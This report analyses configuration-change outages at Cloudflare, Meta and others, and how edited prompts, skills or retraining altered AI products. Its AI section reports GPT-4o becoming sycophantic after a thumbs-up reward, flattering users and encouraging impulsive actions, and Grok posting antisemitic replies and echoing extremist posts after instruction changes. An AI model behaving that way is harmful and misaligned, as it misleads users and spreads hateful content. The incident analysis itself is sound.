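Cloudflare's record offers some evidence on both sides. After the November outage, the company decided it needed to stop single updates from causing widespread harm. The December outage, which came before it had finished that work, was the kind of failure it wanted to prevent. Cloudflare had correctly predicted how the next change would spread, though nobody could have predicted the particular bug. Naming the 200-feature limit as the root cause and raising it would not have prevented the December outage. A broad weakness in how changes spread may be easier to predict than a specific defect. But the February outage, which began in the repair work, better fits the kind of surprise Hochstein expects.

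He had anticipated that kind of failure in Surfing Complexity's *A conjecture on why reliable systems fail* (2017), which proposed that once a system is fairly reliable, most of its major incidents will involve either a manual attempt to fix a minor problem or unexpected behavior in a part of the system meant to improve reliability. He based this on three AWS outages. In one, in 2017, engineers at Amazon's S3 storage service were investigating a slow billing system when their intervention caused a much larger failure.

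Most of the newer cases fit the conjecture fairly well. A manual cleanup contributed to Azure's October 9 outage, and Azure's July 2026 outage began with a repair. AWS had designed its DNS automation for resilience. Hochstein points out in *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (Surfing Complexity, 2025) that the engineers were protecting customers from a security flaw, and that the killswitch was itself a reliability feature. Google's quota policy and the customer changes that led to Azure's October 29 outage are harder to fit.

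The conjecture is hard to test because a mature service contains so many backups, health checks and safety switches that almost any large failure will involve one of them. It also can't be used to estimate how often repairs go wrong, since public reports rarely mention successful ones. Hochstein compares repairs to surgery, which doctors perform despite the risk because they expect leaving the patient alone to be worse. He doesn't conclude that engineers should make fewer repairs.

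His later explanation for these failures is that repairs are often unusual. A company that releases code every day has good tools and plenty of practice for it, but may have neither for a rare fix. This fits the December outage, since nobody had used the killswitch on that type of rule before. It also complicates the usual explanation that configuration outages happen because companies change configuration so often, since a common type of change can still include rare cases that nobody has tried.

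### Limits of the providers' reports

The companies that write these reports choose their own terms, and even basic facts can be inconsistent. Tuber and Trumic say the February outage lasted 6 hours and 7 minutes, but their timeline runs from 17:56 to 23:03, which is 5 hours and 7 minutes. Cloudflare's first report on the November outage implies that core traffic was disrupted for about three hours, while its repair plan a month later gives about two hours and ten minutes. A company may also have legal or commercial reasons to prefer one explanation, and outsiders usually can't check the one it gives. Hochstein notes that GitHub's public account leaves out much of what an engineer would want to know, such as whether the faulty scaling policy was older than the helper program it didn't account for.

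The outages that receive detailed reports are also unusual. AWS commits to publishing a summary only when an event has broad and significant effects, such as the failure of a large part of a service. A bad change that stops at the canary normally affects too few customers to qualify. Public reports therefore overrepresent changes that spread instantly, and would make configuration look especially dangerous even if a typical configuration change were quite safe.

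Several outages in a row can also happen by chance. After Cloudflare's second outage, Hochstein warned that random events often come in clusters. If 12 plane crashes happened at random over a year, the chance of exactly one in each month would be about 1 in 18,600. His warning is sensible, but the comparison is imperfect because it assumes that the crashes are independent. Cloudflare's first two outages both arose from security work, and in both, a fault quickly reached the whole network because the company had no staged rollout for configuration.

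The outage reports leave out harmless changes. Cloudflare rebuilds and sends out one file every five minutes, or about 105,000 times a year, and the public heard about it only when it failed. Cloudflare's engineers had also used the killswitch to limit several incidents before it caused an outage. Without a count of those successes, outsiders can't work out how risky either kind of change was, or how many outages the killswitch had prevented.

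## Whether gradual rollout and automatic checks prevent these outages

Better control of configuration changes should reduce the outages they trigger, but this is hard to confirm because companies rarely publish counts of the outages their safeguards prevented. The most detailed account comes from Meta, which spent several years extending a safeguard called AutoCanary to its most important services.

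### How AutoCanary tests a change

Meta's engineers originally tested configuration changes by hand. In an example from @Scale, an engineer tries a change on one of a service's 12 machines, the canary, but has to know which services read the setting, what a healthy service looks like and how long to wait.

Meta then asked the owners of each service to write this information into a test plan, and built AutoCanary to run the plans automatically. At first, owners also had to list every setting their service read. These lists were often wrong, because services use shared libraries that read settings of their own. Meta now records which settings its millions of servers actually read. When someone changes a setting, AutoCanary takes four steps:

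1. It looks up the services that read the setting.
2. It finds the test plans for those services, if their owners have enrolled them.
3. It runs all the plans at once, applying the new value to a few machines in each service.
4. It blocks the change if any test fails.

### Meta's results

After configuration changes triggered more large issues, Meta doubled AutoCanary's coverage, starting with the services whose failure could do the most damage. Configuration's share of large issues then began to fall. AutoCanary stopped one change that might have caused a particularly large issue, and the main configuration tool triggered no further issues of that size. AutoCanary later covered more than 80% of the services whose failure could cause a large issue.

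This is a before-and-after comparison without a control group, so AutoCanary may not account for all of the improvement. Companies tend to act after a bad spell, and bad spells often end by themselves. Suppose a company has an average of two large issues a quarter, purely at random. After a quarter with five, the next would have fewer than five about 95% of the time even if the company changed nothing. Meta also introduced other safeguards during the same period. Configuration's share of issues could also fall without any drop in the number of configuration issues. For example, ten configuration issues are 25% of 40 issues but only 14% of 70.

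Meta had thousands of services to enroll and couldn't do them all at once, so it could have run a better test by enrolling the critical ones in random order and comparing those already protected with those still waiting.

Individual cases are more convincing in one respect, because the bad change had already harmed some machines and was on its way to the rest. In Meta's April 2026 podcast, engineer Ishwari Aghav describes a change that would have taken down most of the company's advertising services, but engineers caught it in an environment that handled less than 1% of traffic. Her colleague Romano describes an Instagram change that caused errors for users in four regions before engineers traced and reversed it. The staged rollout prevented a worldwide outage, but Romano thinks the company should have caught the change in the first region. These cases show that the safeguards can work, but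 both engineers work on the safeguards and chose their own examples, so we can't tell from them how often the safeguards succeed.

### How false alarms multiply

A test on live machines can fail for reasons unrelated to the change, such as a burst of traffic. Since AutoCanary requires every test to pass, the chance that a safe change gets through is the product of the tests' separate pass rates:

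P(safe change passes) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

In a hypothetical case from @Scale, a safe change has an 86% chance of passing three tests, as it would if each test passed safe changes 95% of the time. Adding three more tests lowers the chance to 23%, but skipping one unreliable test raises it to 76%. The unreliable test therefore passes a safe change only about 30% of the time (0.23 ÷ 0.76), while the other two new tests average about 94%.

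The formula assumes that the tests fail independently. If one burst of traffic can trip several tests together, more safe changes will pass than the formula predicts. Even so, false alarms are likely to be most common for widely used settings, which are also the most dangerous to change. If 50 services read a setting and each service's test wrongly fails 1% of the time, independently of the others, only about 61% of safe changes will pass.

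Engineers who see many false alarms also learn to ignore real ones. Romano says that people who see a failed test may try again because they are convinced the failure was noise. In one case, a bad setting crashed every program that read it, and the engineer kept retrying. Meta's tools compared the attempts, detected the repeated crashes and warned the engineer to stop.

A second failure is stronger evidence of a real fault when the tests are less noisy. With the three tests in the hypothetical case, a safe change fails 14% of the time, so it would fail twice in a row only 2% of the time, which makes a second failure good evidence. With all six tests, a safe change would fail twice in a row 59% of the time, so a second failure would be very weak evidence.

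Meta finds unreliable tests by running them on a change to a setting that no program reads. The change can't break anything, so any failure is a false alarm. A tool called Canary Spec Doctor does this continuously for every test plan and calculates each plan's recent pass rate. AutoCanary skips a plan when its rate is too low and resumes using it when the rate recovers. This cut the average failure rate of individual tests by more than two-thirds. Since then, Meta has seen one large issue that a skipped test might have caught.

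This method does not measure missed faults, so a test that passed every change, good or bad, would get a perfect score. To measure misses, engineers need examples of changes known to be bad. Romano says Meta has recently started collecting labeled examples and measuring both kinds of error, and that it has reduced noise almost tenfold.

### Faults that a canary misses

If a bad change breaks 1% of machines at random, each canary machine has a 99% chance of being unaffected, so the chance that at least one of n canary machines shows the fault is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. This is about 39% with 50 canary machines and about 95% with 300.

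One failed machine in a canary group may not be enough evidence that a change is faulty, because machines also fail for other reasons. If one machine in a thousand would fail during the test anyway, a canary of 300 machines would include at least one such failure 26% of the time. Blocking a change after one failure would therefore cause many false alarms, but waiting for several would require an even larger canary to catch the same fault.

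Real faults often affect particular configurations rather than machines at random. Cloudflare's December 2025 bug affected only websites that used both the older proxy and the standard firewall rules. A canary of any size would have missed it if it included only newer proxies.

Other faults take time to appear, like the delayed crashes at Azure Front Door. Meta's quicker method tests a change for 10 to 15 minutes on a small group of machines and another 10 minutes in one region. Its slower method, for services that need longer to pick up new settings, takes a couple of hours on average. According to Romano, the riskiest and hardest settings to test are those that programs read only at start-up, because a test can finish before any program has restarted. Some of Meta's slower rollouts restart programs for this reason.

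### Experiments with earlier checks

Engineers can also check for errors before a change reaches any live machine. The evidence on these checks is better controlled, because researchers can collect known errors and count how many a tool finds.

In *Early Detection of Configuration Errors to Reduce Failure Damage*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2016) studied settings that a program doesn't use until long after it starts, such as those for switching to a backup. An error in one of these settings can stay hidden until the program needs that setting. At one storage company, hidden errors accounted for 48% of customers' configuration problems but 75% of the severe ones. In one case, a setting for Squid, a web proxy, gave the location of a program that didn't exist. Squid ran for days before it tried to use the setting, then hung for more than seven hours.

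A tool called PCheck finds the code that will use each setting and runs a harmless imitation of it at start-up. If the real code would open a file, for example, the imitation only checks whether the file can be opened. PCheck detected 15 of 21 errors that had caused failures, and 29 of 37 that the researchers had discovered themselves. The first result is the fairer test, because the 37 errors had inspired the tool's design. An existing tool found only 8 of the 21 and 18 of the 37.

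PCheck also reported 282 errors in 830 configuration files from mailing lists and forums, with three false alarms. The blogger acolyer, in a post also titled *Early detection of configuration errors to reduce failure damage*, questions whether all 282 were errors. A file location that doesn't exist on the researchers' computer may have existed on the original one. The researchers counted 188 errors that depended on the computer in this way, so perhaps only 94 were mistakes on the original computers.

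PCheck looks for bad values, so it can't find a bug that a valid value exposes. *Testing Configuration Changes in Context to Prevent Production Failures* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) addresses this by reusing programmers' existing code tests. These tests normally run with default settings, but the researchers adapted thousands of them to run with the settings a company is about to release.

In one example from Hadoop, a system for processing large amounts of data, turning on the authorization check was a valid change, but it exposed a bug that made a later request to refresh a queue fail. When the researchers ran an existing test of the refresh with authorization turned on, the test failed and revealed the bug.

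They tried the method on 64 real failures in five systems. In 51, a setting was wrong, and in the other 13, a valid setting exposed a bug. They also worked out the most failures that two older tools could have detected. In *Configuration Validation with Large Language Models*, Lian, Chen and colleagues (2023) later gave the 51 wrong settings to AI models.

| Method | Wrong settings detected (of 51) | Bugs exposed by valid settings detected (of 13) |
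|---|---|---|
| Spelling and type checker | 3 at most | 0 |
| PCheck | 41 at most | 0 |
| Existing tests run with the new settings | 41 | 10 |
| Same, with 11 tests rewritten | 51 | 11 |
| Best language model (Claude 3 Opus) | 45 | Not tested |

Sun and colleagues detected 62 of the 64 failures with the rewritten tests. But they rewrote tests for settings they already knew had caused problems, so the 51 failures (80%) they detected without rewriting are a better guide to how well the method would work on new failures. The two failures they missed involved code that no existing test ran.

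The method did somewhat worse on 1,055 errors that the researchers made up, missing 300. In about three-quarters of the misses, the tests didn't trigger the error's effects or had no way to detect them. In the rest, the program corrected the value or hid the problem.

The team also tested 92 publicly available configuration files. The tests rejected 85 of 537 values, but 76 of the 85 were correct in their original environment. The team didn't count these as false alarms, because the values didn't work on the server and software version used for testing. A company whose test environment differed from production might see many such rejections.

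Checking a file took 2 to 48 minutes on average, depending on the system. That is reasonable for a planned change, but 48 minutes would be a long wait during an outage.

### Checks by language models

Ciri, the tool built by Lian and colleagues, gives a language model the changed file, some labeled examples and relevant pieces of code. It asks the model the same question several times and uses the most common answer. Each check usually took about a minute or less, and the best model found four more wrong settings than the unmodified software tests. However, the errors came from public bug reports, which the models may have seen in training. Ciri also wasn't designed to find bugs exposed by valid settings, the kind of problem behind the CrowdStrike outage.

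False alarms were a bigger weakness. In a larger test with artificial errors, half of the files were correct. The model with the best overall score flagged 85% of the faulty files, but a quarter of the files it flagged were correct. This implies it wrongly flagged about 28% of the correct files. In practice, most changes are correct. If one file in 100 contained an error, a checker with these rates would raise about 33 false alarms for every error it caught.

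These results come from models that are several generations old. *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* (2026) tested nine newer models on the harder task of finding and fixing errors in a whole network's configuration. The models showed promise in restoring the network but rarely fixed everything and often introduced new faults. The strongest models almost always did better when they saw the full configuration instead of only the faulty files. Models released since then may make fewer mistakes, but a company would still need to test their repairs like any other change.

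### Cloudflare's repairs

In 2026, Cloudflare announced that it had finished "Code Orange: Fail Small", the repair program it began after its outages of November and December 2025. The program's main addition is Snapstone, a system that packages a configuration change, releases it gradually, monitors the effects, and automatically reverses the change if they are bad. Cloudflare's teams could do this before Snapstone, but it took each team considerable work, and many didn't do it.

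Snapstone can handle both a data file like the one that grew too large in November and a switch like the one that caused the December outage. It can help with bugs that engineers didn't foresee, but they have to decide which changes go through it. Cloudflare says only that "in most cases" its internal changes no longer reach the whole network instantly.

Cloudflare also changed what its programs do when they can't use a new configuration. They now keep the last known good configuration where possible, which the company calls failing stale. Otherwise, a program may fail open, letting traffic through without the usual check, or fail closed, blocking it. Bot Management would now fail open if it had no usable file, because letting in some unwanted bots is better than taking customers' websites offline.

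The right choice depends on what the program protects. In Google's Service Control, failing open might be acceptable for quota checks, since some customers would only use more than their share, but for permission checks it could expose private data. Using an old configuration is also risky, because if a company withdrew an employee's access this morning, yesterday's settings would restore it. The system also has to identify the good version correctly, which Azure's failed to do on October 29.

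Engineers at Cloudflare had trouble reaching their own tools during outages because they log in to them through Cloudflare's products. The company has set up backup access to 18 key services and made it available to more staff. On April 7, 2026, more than 200 people practiced using it. Backup access should speed up recovery, but extending it to more staff also gives intruders more accounts to target.

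Cloudflare says a repeat of the November fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system detected it. This is plausible, because that fault crashed the proxy as soon as the proxy loaded the file. But no comparable event has yet tested the repairs. The drill tested whether people could use emergency access, and Cloudflare doesn't describe releasing a deliberately faulty file to see whether Snapstone would stop it.

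Cloudflare had two smaller failures while the work was still under way. The first was a routing error in January 2026 that began at one router in Miami (*post mortem*, Cloudflare's list of incident reports). The second was the outage on February 20, which Hochstein thought had a smaller impact than the earlier outages he had written about (*Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage*, Surfing Complexity, 2026).

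Later incidents also appear to have been limited. For example, outages.live's *Cloudflare* (2026) recorded problems with the company's control panel in the European Union on November 20, 2026, but the network continued to deliver stored copies of customers' files. Pingoru's *Cloudflare Outage History* lists between 78 and 95 incidents of all sizes each month from April to August 2026, with no clear trend. These counts are of little use in judging the repairs, which were mainly meant to make failures smaller, not rarer.

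The lack of another global outage is also weak evidence. If Cloudflare would otherwise average one a year, at random times, it would still have a 61% chance of going six months without one.

### When waiting does harm

Engineers also use configuration changes to end outages and block attacks, and gradual rollout slows those changes too. On November 25, 2026, outages.live recorded delays in updates to some of Cloudflare's firewall rules. Whatever caused the delays, a customer under attack at the time might have had to wait for a new rule to take effect.

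Walcer, Guliani and colleagues, in *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering*, advise engineers to match the risk of a fix to the severity of the outage. They draw this lesson from a 2016 YouTube outage, when a risky attempt to reduce load caused more failures. If everything is already broken, they think engineers can reasonably bypass standard procedures.

The more severe an outage is, the more risk engineers can accept to release a fix quickly. As a rough example, suppose releasing a fix gradually takes an extra 30 minutes, and a bad fix released all at once would take the whole site down for an hour. If the current outage affects 40% of users, waiting does as much harm as 12 minutes of complete failure, so skipping the gradual release is worthwhile if the chance of a bad fix is below 20% (12 ÷ 60). If the outage affects only 1% of users, waiting does as much harm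 as 0.3 minutes of complete failure, and the chance would have to be below 0.5%. These limits assume that the fix either works or takes the site down. If it might also do nothing, engineers should accept less risk.

Engineers have to guess how likely a fix is to go wrong, and they can be overconfident. Walcer and colleagues describe another YouTube outage, which began when engineers released a change to stored-data settings without a canary. The engineers were "pretty sure" the change would be harmless, but it disabled the service for 13 minutes.

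When a company responds to an urgent problem, its most dangerous change may be a less urgent one. In December 2025, Cloudflare released its protection against the React flaw gradually, but turned off the test tool through a system that applies changes instantly. Spreading that second change over an hour would have done customers little harm, unless it had also delayed the protection.

Some files change too often for a slow rollout. Cloudflare produces a new version of its bot-detection file every five minutes. If each version took 30 minutes to reach every server, several newer ones would be waiting before the first had finished. For such files, it may be more practical to check the contents of each new version and fall back on an older one if something is wrong with the new one.

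Slow rollouts can also cause further delays. Meta often tests a hundred or more changes together. If the group fails, engineers have traditionally found the bad change by repeatedly splitting the group in half, which takes about seven rounds for 100 changes. According to Aghav, this used to take at least 8 to 10 hours, while other developers waited for the release. Meta now uses AI to choose about five likely causes to test first, and goes back to splitting the group if none of them is responsible.

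Meta wants to keep a fast route for some changes, and is considering one for automated changes whose risk is more predictable. Reverting to a recent version is also a good candidate for a fast route, since that version has already run on live machines, though the code may have changed since. The company is also developing a way to estimate the risk of each change, according to @Scale, to better balance safety and speed. Such estimates would have to identify dangerous changes that seem routine, as Cloudflare's killswitch and CrowdStrike's new rules seemed to the people who released them.

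## When changed instructions altered AI products in use

Products built on large language models are also configured with instructions written in ordinary language. A language model takes in text and produces text. An agent is a program that calls a model repeatedly and lets it use tools, for example to edit files or issue refunds. Before each call, the program assembles the model's input from several pieces of text, and the user's message may be the shortest of them.

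An AI product's instructions include the system prompt, standing text from the company that runs the product, which might give the assistant a name and list topics to avoid. A coding agent often also reads an instruction file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, with directions for the project it is working on. It may also load a skill, a stored folder of directions for one type of task, when that task comes up.

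An engineer can change an AI product's behavior by editing its instructions, without retraining the model or releasing a new program. A new system prompt on the company's servers can take effect with the next request. An edited instruction file usually takes effect in the next session, and an edited skill the next time an agent loads it.

A single command can change an AI product's instructions. Some of OpenAI's models had developed a habit of mentioning goblins, so the company added a line to the instructions for Codex, its coding agent, to discourage this. For users who liked the goblins, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) offers a command that copies the instructions from a file on the user's computer, deletes every line containing "goblins" and starts Codex with the rest.

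### One edit to a shared skill

Suppose the shop from the payment example uses AI agents to handle 1,000 returns a day. They all follow the same skill, which has them ask for the order number and then whether the customer wants a refund or a replacement. About 300 customers a day choose a replacement. An employee who has seen complaints about long chats adds a line to the skill: "Ask only one question before acting."

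An instruction file saves without an error because any sentence is valid text. A simple rule can reject a timeout of −3 seconds, but no such rule can check whether a sentence will have the intended effect.

The new text then has to reach agents that may still have the old version in memory. A test version of Codex keeps up to 32 skill snapshots in memory, according to Vaughan (2026) in *Codex CLI v0.153.0-alpha.5 & alpha.6*. When someone updates the add-on that supplies a skill, running copies of Codex discard the old snapshot and load the new one the next time they look up the skill. Any task that already has the old text can finish with it.

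If the shop's agents work the same way, returns already in progress end normally. But the next customer gets an agent that asks for the order number, counts that as its one question and issues a refund. After a full day, about 300 people have received refunds instead of the replacements they wanted. Every refund goes through, so no program reports an error. Chats also get shorter, which looks like success. Restoring the old skill is just as quick, but it doesn't correct the refunds already made.

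A program applies a timeout of 3 seconds the same way every time, but the effect of an instruction in a prompt depends on the model and the rest of the input. Another model might not treat asking for an order number as a question, and so might handle returns correctly. Testing an instruction with one model may therefore be of little use in predicting how the next will behave.

### Grok's two incidents in 2025

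Only a few well-documented incidents show changed instructions harming an AI product, and most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. Like the public outage reports, these cases don't show how often such changes do harm, because harmless edits go unreported.

Two of the incidents involved Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that replies to posts on the social network X. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said someone had made an unauthorized change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*.

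xAI normally reviewed prompt changes, but said that this review "was circumvented", as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports. The company didn't say how. It reversed the change, and the replies stopped within a few hours, but it took more than a day to explain them publicly. Its statement gives the time of the edit but not of its removal, and doesn't say whether staff or users noticed the problem first.

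xAI promised stricter review and began publishing Grok's system prompts. It also promised a team, on duty around the clock, to deal with bad answers that its automated systems missed. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) notes that xAI had blamed an employee's unapproved prompt change for an incident in February, when Grok briefly censored sources that accused Musk and President Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The company therefore already had reason to know that its review could fail.

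At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, xAI updated a program that prepared Grok's input, and the update unexpectedly added old instructions that the company no longer meant to use. Grok then posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. Staff noticed bad replies the next morning, according to the xAI statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The update was live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m., so at least three hours passed after staff first noticed the problem before xAI decided to turn off the replies. xAI then removed the code that had added the instructions.

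To find the cause, xAI's engineers ran ablations, tests that remove parts of the instructions to see what changes. They blamed three instructions to Grok: not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", to match the tone of a post, and to reply like a human. A reviewer might well have approved the last two, but xAI found that they led Grok to echo extremist posts in the same thread.

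In this incident, a code change activated dormant instructions, the reverse of most of the outages at Cloudflare and Google, where a configuration change exposed a dormant bug in the code. Anyone classifying the incident by its trigger alone would record a code release, although the instructions caused the harm. Publishing the system prompt offered little protection if the extra lines came from somewhere else, as seems likely.

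Another edit makes xAI's explanation harder to check. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that the company had changed Grok's published instructions over the July 4 weekend, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". xAI also told Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased, and users were complaining of a rightward tilt by July 8, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*. xAI's ablations are evidence that the old lines mattered, but its statement gives no measurements, so outsiders can't tell how much the weekend edit contributed.

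### Claude Code's changed default and added instruction

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, complained for about six weeks that its work had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes: a new default setting, a bug and an added instruction.

The setting was the model's reasoning effort, which controls how long it thinks before answering. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium because long thinking sometimes made the program appear frozen. In its tests, medium effort had slightly lowered quality and made waits much shorter, though the company gives no figures. Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see and change, but most users kept the default. On April 7, the company restored the default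 to high.

The lower default lasted 34 days. Much of the delay came from deciding whether the shorter waits were worth the loss of quality. Detection wasn't the main problem, since Anthropic had expected some loss and complaints arrived early.

On March 26, Anthropic released code meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug made it clear the reasoning at every later turn, so the agent became forgetful and repetitive. The code had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of tests. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on April 10.

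On April 16, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt to make a new model, Claude Opus 4.7, less wordy. The line limited text between the agent's actions to 25 words, and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic had tested the line for several weeks without seeing any decline. But while investigating the complaints, it removed lines from the prompt one by one and used a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6, and Anthropic removed the line on April 20.

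The added line was therefore in use for four days. Anthropic might have taken longer to find it if an investigation had not already been under way. The line also cannot explain most of the complaints. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes the three changes as overlapping, but according to Anthropic's dates, the company had fixed the first two before it added the line.

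A 3% drop is easy to miss. Suppose an agent normally completes 80% of test tasks and a new instruction lowers this to 77%. With 500 tasks for each version, chance alone typically moves the difference by about 2.6 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual statistical standard, a tester would need about 2,900 tasks for each version, or fewer if both versions attempt the same tasks. The shop's bad timeout, by contrast, makes one payment in five fail, so a sample of just 20 payments would have a 99% chance of including at least one failure.

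Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. If a change might reduce quality, it will also wait before releasing it, and then release it gradually. Meta and Cloudflare adopted much the same safeguards for other configuration. Anthropic also wants more of its staff to use the public version of Claude Code, because they had often used a different version from customers.

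### GPT-4o, where the model itself changed

In April 2025, OpenAI had a similar problem, this time after retraining GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) suggests that several training changes combined to cause this, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

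OpenAI had compared the new version with the old one among a small number of users, much like a canary test. Those users seemed to like it, and the automated tests also looked good. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead. A gradual rollout gives little protection when the metric engineers watch improves as the product gets worse.

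The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and internal monitoring that something was wrong. Late that night it edited the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the old model, which took around 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new problems.

The prompt was thus the quick, partial remedy for a fault in the model. xAI used it the same way in July 2025. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it had none, so it searched the web and found a meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". xAI responded by adjusting the prompts, according to a statement quoted by Willison (2025). Companies therefore have the same reason to keep prompt edits fast as they do for other configuration changes.

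### Less certain cases from 2026

Codex may have had a problem like Claude Code's. In a July blog post, Vaughan (2026) says that version 0.144.2 reverted a prompt change affecting Guardian, an automatic review feature. The change had passed all automated checks but made the agent behave worse.

The cause is less clear for the US government's chatbot on America.gov. At its launch on September 29, 2026, it answered a question about fraud in the 2020 presidential election by saying that official assessments had found none large enough to change the result. When asked the same question the next day, it said it didn't comment on past elections. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that it was unclear whether the administration had changed the settings. An edited system prompt, a new filter or a different model could each produce this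 shift overnight.

Users of coding agents face the same difficulty. An agent's harness is the software around the model, usually including its prompts. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier (2026) tested successive harness releases with the same model. With later releases, the agents used nearly twice as much text and nearly twice as many tool calls, but the share of software bugs they fixed didn't improve significantly. People who noticed a decline after a harness update consistently blamed the model. Their complaints can alert engineers to a problem but lead them to investigate the wrong part of the product.

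### Detecting worse answers when nothing crashes

| Incident | What changed | Time in use | How the problem came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, May 2025 | System prompt | Probably hours | Strange replies in public; who noticed first is unknown |
| Grok, July 2025 | Old instructions added by a code update | 16 hours | Staff saw bad replies the next morning |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | The model | About five days | User feedback and internal monitoring |
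| Claude Code, March 2026 | Default reasoning effort | 34 days | User complaints |
| Claude Code, April 2026 | One line of the system prompt | Four days | Broader tests during an investigation |

When Cloudflare's proxy crashed in November 2025, an automated test detected the problem three minutes after the first errors. In the AI incidents, the services kept answering, so the number of failed requests would have looked normal. In August 2026, Grok users reported nonsensical replies while xAI said its services were operational, according to The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026). Both accounts could be true if xAI meant only that Grok was responding.

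Ordinary software can also fail silently, as Cloudflare's older proxy did that day when it produced wrong bot scores. But a wrong score is easier to check for than a worse answer from an AI product, because engineers can specify the normal range of scores in advance.

Complaints are a weak signal, especially during a gradual rollout, which limits the harm but also reduces the number of complaints that could reveal it. Suppose the shop normally gets 40 complaints a day, and one in 20 of the 300 customers with an unwanted refund complains. The 15 extra complaints would stand out, since chance alone would produce a total of 55 or more on only 1% or 2% of days. But if the shop had given the new skill to just 5% of its agents, they would normally draw two complaints a day, and the bad line would add less than one. The shop would need about two weeks to see a reasonably clear difference.

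Comparing how many customers received replacements would help the shop much more than waiting. The rate would be about 30% for agents with the old skill and zero for those with the new one. With the old skill, the chance of seeing no replacements in 15 returns is about 0.5%, so the problem would be obvious on the first morning. But the shop would have to know to measure replacements, and the employee who added the line was thinking about the length of chats.

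In November 2025, after users had complained about its model's overfamiliar tone, OpenAI first measured how often the model mentioned goblins. It found the first link to a cause only with a later model, GPT-5.4, when it compared ChatGPT's personality settings. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, about 78 times the rate in other responses. OpenAI then found that a reward used to train that personality had favored creature metaphors, and that the habit had spread to responses that didn't use the personality. It retired the personality in March 2026, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so that model had the habit too.

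## Experiments on agents that edit their own instructions and skills

Instruction files for coding agents became common only in 2025, but they already "evolve like configuration code", according to *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of 2,303 files for Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot. Depending on the tool, 59% to 67% of the files had been edited several times. For Claude Code and Codex, a typical edit came about a day after the previous one. Most edits added a little text and removed hardly any. In a sample of 100 edits, 92 added, changed or deleted an instruction, and the other eight only tidied the file. About three-quarters of the files the researchers read closely covered testing, but only 15% covered security.

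Skills change in a similar way. *Agent Skill Evolution* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed the histories of 3,159 skills with at least two versions. Between the first and last versions, 55% of the revised skills gained or lost a rule or a step in a procedure. An AI agent or bot signed 37.6% of the edits, about the same share as for other changes in those projects. AI therefore already writes many of the instructions AI agents follow, though a signature doesn't show whether a person checked the edit.

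### Whether written instructions help

Wang, Zhao and colleagues also measured the effect of adding one rule to a skill. They took rules that people had added, wrote requests that needed them, and gave each model either the old or the new version of the skill. Across 16 models, the share of answers that followed the rule rose from about 25% with the old version to 66% with the new one. The effect on finished work was smaller. Correctness was about ten percentage points higher with the new version when people judged the work of three agents without knowing which version each had used.

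More instructions don't always produce better work. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents on 300 tasks from popular projects and 138 from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had supplied instruction files. The agents tried each task without an instruction file and with one that a model had written, and they also tried the 138 tasks with the developers' own files.

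Model-written files lowered the success rate by 0.5 points on the first set of tasks and 2 points on the second, differences that chance could easily explain. They also raised costs by 20% and 23%. The developers' files raised success by 2.4 points, again within the range of chance, and raised costs by up to 19%. The developers' files did significantly better than the model-written ones. (The paper gives the gap as 7%, but its averages imply about 4.4 points.)

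The agents responded to the files. They used a tool called uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more code, which cost money without solving many more tasks. Each agent tried each task only once per setting, so the experiment could have missed a real effect of a few points. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026), a smaller test on three projects, also detected no gain in correctness, although one way of loading the files reduced wasted test runs.

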